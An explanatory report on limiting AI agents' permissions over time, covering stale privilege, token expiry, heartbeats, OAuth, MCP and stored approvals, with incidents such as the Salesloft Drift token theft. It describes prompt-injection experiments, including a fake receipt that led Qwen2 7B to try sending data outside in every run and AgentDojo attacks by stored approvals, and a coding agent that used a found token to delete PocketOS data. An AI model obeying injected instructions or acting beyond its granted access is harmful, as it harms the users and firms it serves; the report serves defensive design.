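Three of the six units in the top row come from permissions the agent received too early, such as the power to pay while it was still reading mail. The other three are stale, meaning they come from permissions the agent had finished using. Granting each permission only at first use removes the early units but leaves all the stale ones.

Yu and colleagues used stale exposure as the direct measure of what they called privilege creep. They measured it separately from permissions the task never needs, and they also counted permissions that remain usable after the last step. They replayed 12 scripted workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations under four arrangements. The table gives the averages, with early exposure calculated from the other figures.

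| Arrangement | Total exposure | Early | Stale | Never needed | Permissions left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, throughout | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Each permission from first use onwards | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Narrowing the scope from full access to only what the task needed cut total exposure by 78% but didn't reduce stale exposure. A grantor who reports only the total could therefore attribute the improvement to better expiry when it came entirely from the narrower scope.

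The stale exposure figure depends on the length of the workflows. If each of T steps needs one new permission and the agent keeps them all, stale exposure is T(T − 1)/2, or 3 units for three steps and 21 for seven. Because it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, long tasks benefit most from ending each permission when the agent no longer needs it.

The zeros in the bottom row are also built in, because the researchers wrote down in advance which permission each step needed and the system followed this answer key, or oracle. They present the result as an upper bound on what expiry could achieve. A real system would have to work out each step's needs, and the previous section showed how often models misjudge them. The workflows also had no branches, retries or repeated permissions, which would make it harder to tell when the agent had finished with a permission. The invoice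 agent is an easier case than most because its steps always come in the same order, so ordinary software could issue and end each permission.

A small experiment tested whether stale permissions help an attack succeed. Qwen2 7B, an older and fairly weak model, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved reply was sent, the model received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so in all 12 attack runs. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had ended with the sending step. It completed the legitimate work every time.

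The test covered one model, one workflow and one attack, with three nearly identical runs per arrangement. The timing also favoured step-by-step expiry, because the attack came after the agent had finished sending. The system mostly checked the permission's name and ignored details such as the recipient, so an instruction that arrived earlier, while the permission was still active, could have changed the address on the approved reply.

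### A number of uses

A time limit restricts a slow agent much more than a fast one. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the problem as a product:

possible unauthorised operations = speed × lifetime

Suppose a grantor issues a credential that lasts 60 seconds and withdraws the permission immediately afterwards, but the service accepts the credential until it expires. A person making one request a second could still make 60 requests. Software could make 6,000 at 100 requests a second, or 600,000 at 10,000 a second.

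Parakhin's alternative is a credential that works for n operations, after which the agent must return to the issuer for another. If the grantor withdraws the permission after k operations, the agent can perform at most n − k more. A faster agent uses them up sooner but doesn't get any more. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, recommends limiting the number of operations for the same reason.

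Parakhin simulated an agent making 100 requests per tick, the simulator's unit of time, after the grantor had withdrawn permission. A credential lasting 60 ticks allowed 6,000 unauthorised requests. A cancellation that took five ticks to reach the agent allowed 500, and a credential good for 50 uses allowed 50. The agent's request rate never varied, so these results confirm the formulas but add little evidence about real systems.

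The other two scenarios give weaker support. With ten slow agents in a simulated bank, a limit of 60 uses allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, slightly more than the 29.9 under a time limit. In a scenario where an agent began to misbehave, a limit of 100 uses allowed 16 unauthorised operations, compared with 2,950.8 under a time limit. However, the time limit was 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300, so the credential could not expire.

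The advantage of a count therefore depends on how fast whoever holds the key can act. Parakhin advises against purely time-limited credentials for agents that perform more than about ten operations a second. The invoice agent is far slower than that, but a thief with its key could write a script that sends payments as fast as the bank accepts them.

Allowing fewer uses per credential means contacting the issuer more often. With 50 uses, 2% of operations require contact, and with 10 uses, 10% do. Zhou and Zhang point out that the system must check the remaining count and reserve a use in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two agents could both see that one use was left and both take it.

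A count doesn't limit the harm from each use, as Parakhin acknowledges, and an attacker can choose the most damaging operations. Unused operations stay available indefinitely unless the credential also has a time limit. For each invoice, the firm could combine the limits by issuing a token that allows one payment of up to $2,000 within ten minutes.

### Loss of contact with the parent process

Agents can start other agents, which may keep working after someone stops the agent that started them. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding agent that gives 50 sub-agents one-hour tokens. Its operator notices faulty patches and shuts it down, but the sub-agents can go on changing the code until their tokens expire.

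Deochake's solution makes a sub-agent's access depend on a regular signal from its parent, called a heartbeat. Every 10 seconds, the parent signs a short, time-stamped message. The sub-agent must attach a recent one to each request, and the service rejects any that is more than 30 seconds old. If the parent stops signing, its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds, plus any difference between the clocks. Nobody needs to send a cancellation, and the service can check the signature without contacting the issuer. In a test with these settings, access ended after 39.2 seconds, whereas a one-hour token could have lasted up to 3,600 seconds.

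Deochake also tested five sub-agents running GPT-4o-mini. After the parent stopped, sub-agents with ordinary tokens made 175 further tool calls in 44.7 seconds, and their tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats set for a 20-second limit, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then lost access. They made about four calls a second in both cases, so the heartbeat only shortened the time available, and the number of calls still depended on the agents' speed.

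The scheme can also block legitimate work. In a simulation where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Accepting only heartbeats up to 10 seconds old raised that to 1.11%, so a grantor who wants faster shutdown has to accept more interruptions. If a service's clock is 30 seconds behind, sub-agents can keep access for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops, and if the clock is more than 30 seconds ahead, the service refuses everyone.

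Heartbeats help only once the parent has stopped. If an attacker takes control of a parent and leaves it running, the heartbeats continue. An attacker who steals the signing key can produce heartbeats without the parent, which is why Deochake keeps the key in secure hardware.

### Zero standing privilege and just-in-time access

Just-in-time access is the usual way to leave an agent with zero standing privilege between tasks. An issuer grants a permission at the start of a task and ends it when the task is over.

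Making tokens short-lived isn't enough to end an agent's permission. If an invoice agent can get a ten-minute payment token whenever it asks, 144 requests a day will keep its access to payments continuous. An attacker who takes over the agent can make the same requests. In effect, the agent still has a standing permission, which is now to get tokens from the issuer.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests five-minute tokens that agents must keep refreshing. If the grantor withdraws the permission, the next refresh fails, so the agent can use its current token for at most five more minutes. Each refresh adds a delay, and unless someone withdraws the permission, the agent can keep refreshing its token indefinitely, even when it has no work to do.

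A design published by the Cloud Security Alliance also uses five-minute tokens, but limits the number of renewals so that one task can't last forever. An agent with a long task can renew its token with the same scope or a narrower one until it reaches the limit. The issuer still needs a way to check that a new task is real, or the agent could get around the limit by claiming to have started another.

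For the invoice agent, that evidence can come from the firm's own records. Before issuing a payment token, the issuer could check that an employee has approved an unpaid invoice for that supplier and amount. The agent would get 40 tokens for 40 approved invoices, and an attacker who controlled it on a day with nothing to pay would get none.

The issuer would still have standing permission to create payment tokens, so the firm would have to protect it carefully. Protecting the issuer should be easier than protecting the agent, because the issuer can run fixed code and never needs to read email from strangers.

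### The Salesloft Drift theft

Just-in-time access is harder to arrange when an agent must respond at any hour. Drift, an AI chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft, works on business websites and connects to the other systems those businesses use, such as Salesforce, where they keep sales and client records. In 2025 attackers stole the tokens Drift used for these connections.

According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers were in the company's GitHub account between March and June. They used personal access tokens, which let software act as a GitHub user, to explore the account and look for secrets. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens.

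Attackers used these tokens from August 8 to at least August 18, according to Google's account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large amounts of Salesforce data, then searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. On August 9 they also used Drift tokens to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

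On August 20, 12 days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. An access token gives software direct access to a service and usually expires, while a refresh token lets the software obtain new access tokens without asking the customer again. Someone who steals both may be able to keep getting in after the access token expires, so a short access token lifetime gives little protection if the refresh token lasts much longer.

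Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's notice on August 20 asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that attackers had stolen their tokens. On August 28, Google warned that the theft extended beyond Salesforce and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Clari/Salesloft could cancel the tokens it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with their own keys had to revoke them in each connected service. The company took Drift offline from September 5 to September 16.

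Expiring refresh tokens would have limited how long the attackers could use each one they copied. It might not have ended the theft, because anyone still inside Drift's cloud environment could have taken the replacements too. Shorter lifetimes might have helped more with the credentials stolen before and after those tokens. A GitHub token copied in March would have been useless by June if it had lasted only a week, as would any password or cloud key that had expired before the attackers found it in the stolen records. Salesloft later stopped allowing personal access tokens for access to its GitHub account and shortened sessions on its internal systems. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to set session timeouts in Salesforce.

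### What an early ending costs

A permission can expire while the agent is still using it. Suppose an agent has a ten-minute token for an invoice run, but several supplier lookups time out and the run takes 11 minutes. If the token expires before the agent pays, the invoice waits for the next run. If it expires after the agent has sent the payment but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may not know whether to pay again. Zhou and Zhang note that a service may block a duplicate without reporting whether the original request went through.

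The firm can reduce this risk by giving each invoice a unique payment reference and checking how much time is left on the permission before making each payment. It can also give the agent a separate read-only permission to check the payment's status. This second permission can safely last longer than the permission to pay.

Expired credentials also cause outages, as the 1Password survey showed, and GitGuardian gives fear of outages as the reason teams leave leaked credentials in place. A yearly renewal is easy to forget. Very short lifetimes can make that less likely, because a firm can't replace tokens by hand every ten minutes and has to automate renewal from the start. The agent then depends on the system that issues the tokens, and if that system fails for a day, the agent can't pay anyone.

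Some damage happens too quickly for any of these time limits to help. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's data took nine seconds, which is shorter than the lifetime of a five-minute token or the 40-second heartbeat limit. A single-use token would also have allowed the deletion, because the deletion took only one command.

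## Writing the limits into credentials, protocols and payments

The firm now has limits for each payment: it must go to an approved supplier, be no more than $2,000, and happen within ten minutes. These limits have no effect unless software refuses payments that break them. Many online services enforce limits like these with OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs, maintains OAuth and its extensions.

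### From consent to refresh token

Before OAuth, people who wanted an outside program to use their account usually gave it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The program had to store the password and got far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out the others too. OAuth gives each program its own credential.

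If the invoice agent used OAuth to read the firm's mail, the process would go like this:

1. The agent's software sends an administrator at the firm to an authorization server, usually run by the mail provider, with a list of the scopes it wants. In OAuth, a scope is a short text label such as "mail.read".
2. The administrator logs in, sees the list and consents. The agent never receives the password.
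3. The authorization server issues a temporary code, which the agent's software exchanges for an access token.
4. The software attaches the token to every request. The mail service checks that the token is still valid and covers the request.
5. When the access token expires, the software can send a refresh token to the authorization server and get a new access token.

An agent can use a refresh token to get new access tokens without the administrator consenting again, but only with the same scope or a narrower one. If the refresh token never expires, the agent still has a standing permission, even when each access token lasts only ten minutes.

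The short lifetime still helps if only the access token leaks. The agent's software sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the mail service, so a thief who breaks into the mail service's logs won't find it, though one who breaks into the agent's own storage may find both tokens.

Hardt makes refresh tokens optional. The invoice agent doesn't need one for payments, because the issuer can create an access token for each approved invoice. For the mailbox, the firm could allow a refresh token that expires 30 days after consent, however often the agent uses it. If each use restarted the 30 days, an active agent would never lose access.

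OAuth also lets a program request tokens under its own identity, using access that the owner arranged in advance. The program authenticates with its own secret and can get a new token at any time. Removing the refresh token wouldn't limit this access, because the secret is now the standing permission.

### The Vercel breach

OAuth narrows access only if the user agrees to narrow permissions at the consent screen. In June 2025 Context.ai released an office tool whose agents could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in the tool's cloud environment. The intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens, and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's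 email and document system, Google Workspace.

Vercel's security bulletin (2026) confirms that the incident began with Context.ai. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and then moved into internal systems. The attacker then decrypted some customers' environment variables, settings that often contain passwords and keys. Vercel told the affected customers to replace those credentials immediately, and closed the incident on October 16.

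The "Allow All" detail comes from Context.ai, which has an interest in drawing attention to Vercel's choices. Context.ai also says that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access to the company's workspace. An organisation can prevent this by requiring an administrator to approve outside applications, or by limiting which scopes employees may grant. If the employee had granted access only to the documents they wanted to edit, the stolen token would have opened only those documents.

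### Stating the amount and the payee

Even a careful administrator can't express the firm's payment limits with ordinary scopes. A scope such as "payments" lets the agent pay, but doesn't limit how much or to whom. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a field called `authorization_details`, which contains a structured description of what the program may do. One example they give is a request to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant.

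The table shows how the firm could use it to let the agent pay a $1,240 invoice from a supplier called Harrow Paper. The first three fields apply to the token as a whole, and the others go inside `authorization_details`.

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `aud` | The bank's payment service | Other services should refuse the token |
| `exp` | 10:10, ten minutes after issue | The bank refuses the token after this time |
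| `jti` | A unique identifier | The bank can recognise and refuse a second use |
| `type` | `supplier_payment` | The bank knows which fields to expect and how to read them |
| `actions` | `initiate` | The agent can start a payment but can't cancel one |
| `instructedAmount` | 1,240.00 US dollars | The bank refuses any other amount |
| `creditorName` and `creditorAccount` | Harrow Paper and the account number in the firm's records | The bank refuses an account number taken from a fraudulent email |
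| `remittanceInformationUnstructured` | Invoice 2207 | The payment record shows what the money was for |

The bank has to define the `supplier_payment` type and write software to enforce it. The bank can't tell whether invoice 2207 is genuine, so the issuer must check that before creating the token. The issuer can also refuse to create a token for more than $2,000. Each token covers a single payment, so either the issuer or the bank has to keep a running total to enforce the monthly cap of $30,000.

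Lodderstedt and colleagues require the authorization server to reject a request that contains an unknown type or field. Otherwise, a server that ignored a misspelled spending limit could issue a token with no limit. The user could also alter a request that passes through their browser, so a program that needs to prevent this has to sign the request or send it directly to the server.

An entry permits every combination of the values in its fields, so one that lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos" permits all four combinations. A grantor who wants the program only to read contacts and write photos has to use two entries. The firm can likewise write its separate, longer-lasting permission to check a payment as a token that covers only `status`.

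The extension has no general method for deciding whether one grant is narrower than another. Permission to write may include permission to read on one service but not on another, so the authorization server needs separate comparison rules for each type. Programs also have to learn which types a service accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an IETF draft from June, proposes a way for programs to look this up automatically and to find out what was missing when a service rejects a request. Zhou and Zhang observe that the emerging industry standards for agents still rely on coarse scopes.

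### Passing a permission to another agent

If the invoice agent hands work to a helper, the helper needs a credential too. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how the agent can send its token to the authorization server and request a new one for a particular service, possibly with a narrower scope. The new token can either make the helper indistinguishable from the original holder (impersonation) or name both of them (delegation). Delegation makes an investigation easier, because the bank's records then show which agent acted and for whom.

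A helper's permission shouldn't outlast the permission it came from. The authorization server can ensure this by choosing the earlier of two times:

new expiry = min(parent's expiry, time of issue + requested lifetime)

If the invoice agent's token ends at 10:10 and the helper asks for ten minutes at 10:04, the helper gets six.

RFC 8693 doesn't require a new token to expire by the time the token exchanged for it does. It treats the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two. In both worked examples in its appendix, the new token lasts an hour and outlives the original, by about 50 minutes in one case and 59 in the other. RFC 8693 also warns that if the server doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. If such a server issued hour-long tokens, as in the examples, a thief could exchange a ten-minute token seconds before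 it expired and get another hour of access. A firm that uses token exchange therefore has to add the expiry rule itself.

The standard can record a whole chain of delegation, with each earlier agent nested inside the record of the next. However, services must base their decisions on the token's own limits and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as information only. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that reducing a chain to its latest member discards what a service needs to judge the request. Tallam's alternative gives an agent only the permissions that everyone in the chain holds:

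authority of the chain = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Each C is the set of unexpired permissions held by one member. If the invoice agent can read invoices and send payments, and the helper can read invoices and contracts, then while working for the invoice agent the helper can only read invoices. Once the invoice agent's permission to read them expires, the helper can't read them either, even if its own permission hasn't expired. In tests of Tallam's policy software, the narrowing rule held in every trial and each decision took a few microseconds. Tallam leaves testing the full system with live agents to future work.

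Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the issuer. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The issuer starts with a secret key k, and each new condition produces a new code:

s₀ = HMAC(k, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "invoice folder only")

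s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "expires at 10:06")

The issuer gives the invoice agent the identifier, the first condition and s₁. The agent adds the expiry time, calculates s₂ and passes s₂, but not s₁, to the helper. The helper can't remove the expiry time, because it would need s₁ to produce a valid code without it. When the helper makes a request, the mail service starts from k, recalculates every code and checks that every condition is met. If the helper added "expires at 11:00", the 10:06 condition would still apply.

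This kind of narrowing is a strong guarantee, but it only covers the size of the permission. Zhou and Zhang point out that a language model may have chosen the scope. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that even when permissions are valid, a small misunderstanding can pass down a long chain unquestioned if each agent carries out any request that isn't clearly forbidden. They want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. Otherwise, a helper could receive a narrow token to pay the wrong supplier.

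Work on recording these chains consistently is at an early stage. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards lack a uniform way to show which agent is acting for whom, or what kind of entity it is. The proposal is an individual draft, published on April 30, 2026 and set to expire on November 1.

### Tying a token to its holder

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which anyone with a copy can use. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, ties the token to a cryptographic key. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the software uses the private key to sign a short message containing the time, a unique identifier, the type and address of the request, and a code derived from the token. The service checks the signature against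 the fingerprint, and someone who has copied only the token can't produce that signature.

Refresh tokens need this protection even more because they usually last longer. WorkOS, which sells login software, advises applications that cannot keep a secret to either tie their refresh tokens to the sender or replace them after each use. Replacement helps expose theft because if the agent and a thief both try to use the same refresh token, the authorization server receives it twice and can cancel the access.

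Neither method helps much if the attacker controls the machine the agent runs on, because the attacker can then use the private key as well. Prompt injection also gets past both, since the agent itself makes and signs the request.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026, version dated July 28) explains how to apply OAuth when an agent reaches a tool over the web. Authorization is optional in MCP, and tools that communicate with the agent through a local process take credentials from their environment instead. The limits on such a tool depend on the key someone has put in that environment.

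For remote tools, the agent's software must name the server where it intends to use a token. That server must reject tokens issued for any other server, and must not pass the agent's token on. As a result, a compromised mail server can't use the token it receives from the invoice agent to make payments elsewhere. Tabata (2026) explains in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application and can cross several systems and organisations, so a token could reach the wrong party at many points.

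The protocol also recommends least privilege. When the agent's software first contacts a server without a token, the server should reply with the scopes the request needs, and the software should ask for only those. If the reply doesn't name any, the software asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a careless developer could include every scope the server supports.

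If the agent later needs more, the server refuses the request and names the missing scopes. The software then asks for a new token using this rule:

new request = scopes requested before ∪ scopes needed now

An agent that starts with permission to read files and later needs to write one ends up with both permissions. The rule prevents the agent from losing a permission it still needs, but nothing in this procedure removes a permission it no longer needs. In the terms Yu and colleagues used to measure excess permissions, the agent avoids early exposure but accumulates all the stale exposure. The firm can limit this by making the agent start each invoice with a new request that covers only reading.

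Software acting for a user should normally ask for the extra scopes it needs, while software acting on its own behalf may stop instead. Stopping and alerting an employee is safer for the invoice agent because its needs hardly ever change, so a request for more scope could mean it has read a malicious email.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the authorization server decide whether to issue refresh tokens, and the agent's software must not assume it will get one. MCP's *OIDC refresh token guidance* warns that a malicious program could register as supporting refresh tokens to obtain long-lived access. It suggests that authorization servers add their own checks, such as a list of approved domains.

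### Payment mandates

Shoppers who let an agent buy things for them face the same problem as the firm, but usually have no accounts department to check the purchases. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, digitally signed records of what the buyer has authorised. A buyer who is present can sign a mandate for an exact basket of goods and price. To let the agent act later, the buyer can sign one in advance with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline.

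A mandate signed in advance is a permission with a spending cap and an expiry date. If somebody authorises up to $200 for a concert ticket by Friday, the agent can buy one for $180 on Thursday, but a purchase for $220 or on Saturday is outside the mandate. The signature lets the seller and the payment company check the terms without relying on the agent's account of them, and it gives both sides evidence if the buyer later disputes the purchase.

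The cap would still let the agent pay $199 for a ticket available elsewhere for $120, which is the weakness Sharma and colleagues identified. Somebody also needs to record when the agent has used a mandate meant for one purchase. Otherwise, two sellers could each accept the same mandate, and the buyer would pay for two tickets.

### Where to put the check

If the firm writes "never pay more than $2,000" into the agent's instructions, a hidden instruction in an email might still cause the agent to ignore the limit. Microsoft's guidance on agent permissions warns against relying on prompts or on assurances that an agent will only do a certain thing. It recommends that every service an agent calls check the agent's role and scope each time, even if the software coordinating the agent has already done so. If one service skips the check because it assumes that another has made it, an attacker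 can exploit that service.

The best place for the check is the service that controls the resource. If the bank compares each payment with the amount and payee in the token, it can refuse a payment outside those limits, whatever the agent was persuaded to attempt. Many services accept only a broad key, though, and a firm that can't rewrite its bank's software can instead put a gateway between the agent and the bank. The gateway holds the broad key, the agent receives only narrow tokens, and the gateway makes a payment only when the token allows it. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar research system called SUDP. The user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian, which holds the credentials, carries out only the operation that matches.

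A gateway can also apply rules that depend on what the agent has already done. Tallam observes that authorization software usually checks each request on its own, so it can miss the dangerous combinations of access described earlier. A gateway that keeps a history of requests can block the one that would complete such a combination. The invoice agent's gateway can use that history to add up payments and block any that would take the month's total above $30,000.

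All of this works only if the agent has no other route to the resource. Checks in the agent's own framework may miss requests sent through a browser or by another program, so some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey intercept web traffic or confine the tools' processes. In the PocketOS case, the agent found a working token in a file, and a gateway would not have helped if the agent could still use that token directly. When the firm moves to a gateway, it should cancel the old payment key and give the gateway a new one, in case a copy of the old key is still somewhere the agent can read.

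## Approvals the agent remembers

When a payment falls outside the limits, a gateway can hold it and ask an employee to approve it. Many agents similarly ask for approval and then offer to remember the answer, often with a button labelled "always allow". Anyone who clicks it creates a standing permission, usually in the middle of other work and without seeing how much that permission covers.

### From one click to a stored rule

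An approval prompt usually shows a whole action, such as a command and the file it will change. To remember the approval, the software has to turn that action into a rule it can compare with later ones, keeping some details and dropping others. For example, if a user of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, permanently approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who can read or edit one file, Gemini CLI stores a rule for `chmod`. It can then change the permissions on other files without asking.

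Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, worked out how eight coding agents store approvals. They read each agent's source code, then checked their conclusions by changing one detail of an approved action at a time. Four of the agents create reusable rules. The table shows what each of the four would store if a user chose to always allow `python3 runner.py`, a command that runs a script.

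| Agent | What it stores | What the rule then allows |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool, "shell" | Any command in the terminal |
| Gemini CLI | The command root, `python3` | Any Python script |
| Codex | The start of the command, `python3 runner.py` | That script, with any options added after it |
| OpenCode | The exact command | Only the same command |

Codex's rule can also be much wider than this. If the rule stores only `python3` as the start of the command, it covers any Python script, as in Gemini CLI. Codex writes its rules to a file that every later session loads, whatever the project. The file doesn't record the task or the reason for the approval. Gemini CLI and Goose also save their rules to a file, while OpenCode's rules apply only within one project.

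The other four agents work differently. Cline and Continue rely on settings, OpenHands keeps an approval for one conversation, and Aider stores only refusals.

Users can't always tell how long an approval will last. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that new sessions in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, started without the folder permissions users had granted in earlier sessions, but those permissions still worked if a user reopened the old session.

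### How quickly approvals accumulate

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each agent could do without asking after a period of ordinary use. They had the agents' approval systems store rules from a series of command-line tasks, then tested those rules on actions from other tasks:

exposure after h tasks = P(allowed with stored approvals | needs approval without them)

| Agent | After 1 task | After 64 tasks |
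|---|---|---|
| Goose | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 12% | 84% |
| Codex | Not stated | 12% |
| OpenCode | Not stated | 11% |

Goose reached 100% at once because its rule covers everything the tool can do. Gemini CLI was already at 44% after two tasks. Codex and OpenCode finished with nearly the same percentage even though OpenCode's rules are narrower, so exposure also depends on how closely a user's later work resembles their earlier work.

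The measure counts every action that no longer needs approval, and most of those are harmless, so it also reflects convenience. After 64 tasks, a Gemini CLI user would see 84% fewer prompts on new work, compared with 11% fewer for an OpenCode user.

### What stored approvals add to an attack

To find out how much this helps an attacker, the researchers ran 508 cases from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks with hidden attacks, on six models. They gave each model between 0 and 64 earlier tasks' worth of approvals, and chose those tasks without checking whether the approvals would be useful in the attack. They then split the success rate into three parts:

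attack success = P(model attempts the harmful action) × P(it runs without a prompt | attempt) × P(attack works | it runs)

GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 36.8% of cases with no stored approvals and in 40.8% after 64 tasks, so its behaviour hardly changed. The share of attempts that ran without an approval prompt rose from zero to 99.5%. Of the actions that ran, 68.7% achieved the attacker's goal. Multiplying the three rates for 64 tasks gives an overall attack success rate of 27.9%. The overall rate was already 5.3% after one task and 17.5% after eight.

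The next table compares ways of limiting stored approvals after 64 tasks. It gives the range across the four models that stored approvals clearly affected: GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| What carries over from earlier approvals | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The same tool within a wider group, such as one email domain | 1.6% to 11.6% |
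| The same tool on exactly the same resource | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Nothing, with Progent writing rules for each task | 0% to 0.9% |
| Nothing, with PAuth's limit to the current task | 0% |
| Nothing, because approvals end with the task | 0% |

Attacks on Llama 3.3 70B never succeeded more than 0.4% of the time, and none succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5. Both models rarely attempted the harmful action. After 64 tasks, Llama attempted it in 2.6% of cases and Claude in 0.2%, and the stored approvals let every attempt run. The low rates therefore reflect the models' behaviour, and a firm relying on them would have nothing else to block the action if an attack did persuade the model.

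The zeros also depend on the test's design. In every case, the current task didn't require the harmful action, so an approval limited to that task could never cover it. The invoice agent is harder to protect because the harmful action, paying a fraudulent invoice, is the kind of action its task requires.

A separate experiment suggests that an agent can still do its job when approvals end early. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a system for coding agents that withdraws a temporary permission when the piece of work that justified it is over. PORTICO rejected all ten later attempts to reuse a permission, while a version that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. Both completed the same share of tasks. However, ten attempts is a small number, and the tests didn't include work that legitimately needed an old permission again, which is where users would notice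 the drawback of withdrawing it.

### Why an exact match can still be wrong

A rule that matches the resource exactly still leaves out the reason for the approval. Suppose an employee allows an agent to email a sales summary to the firm's accountant, and the stored rule covers sending email to that address. A hidden instruction in a later task could cause the agent to send the accountant something private, and the rule would allow it even though nobody approved that message.

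What an approved command does can also change. If someone approves `python3 runner.py` on Monday and another person edits the script on Tuesday, the same command does something different on Wednesday. Zhang and colleagues tested similar changes on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, using the products' own approval systems. Across 55 cases, stored approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

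Agents with broader rules were generally more vulnerable. When only a script's contents changed, the increase was 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. These figures come from only two cases, each repeated five times, so their exact size means little. But they show that even a precise rule about a command can fail to detect a change in what the command does.

### The cost of asking every time

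The simplest remedy is for the agent to remember no approvals and ask again for every task. However, the AgentDojo test counted each new approval prompt as stopping the attack, because the software withheld any action that needed approval. In practice, a person would answer the prompt, and people approve nearly everything.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported the 93% approval rate mentioned earlier for its coding agent, Claude Code. By August 2026 the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably routine, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

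Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most prompts in its product with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

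Fatigue also leads people to store very broad approvals. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some terminal commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules such as "any Python command", which amount to nearly the same thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision, often because it showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files.

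Better prompts would help with that, but fewer prompts may not make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused each action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

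The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided everything individually. Participants with rules had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, while the other group approved 40%. The study can't establish the cause, because the groups differed in several ways and Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules. The few "never" rules blocked 31 unwanted actions without a prompt.

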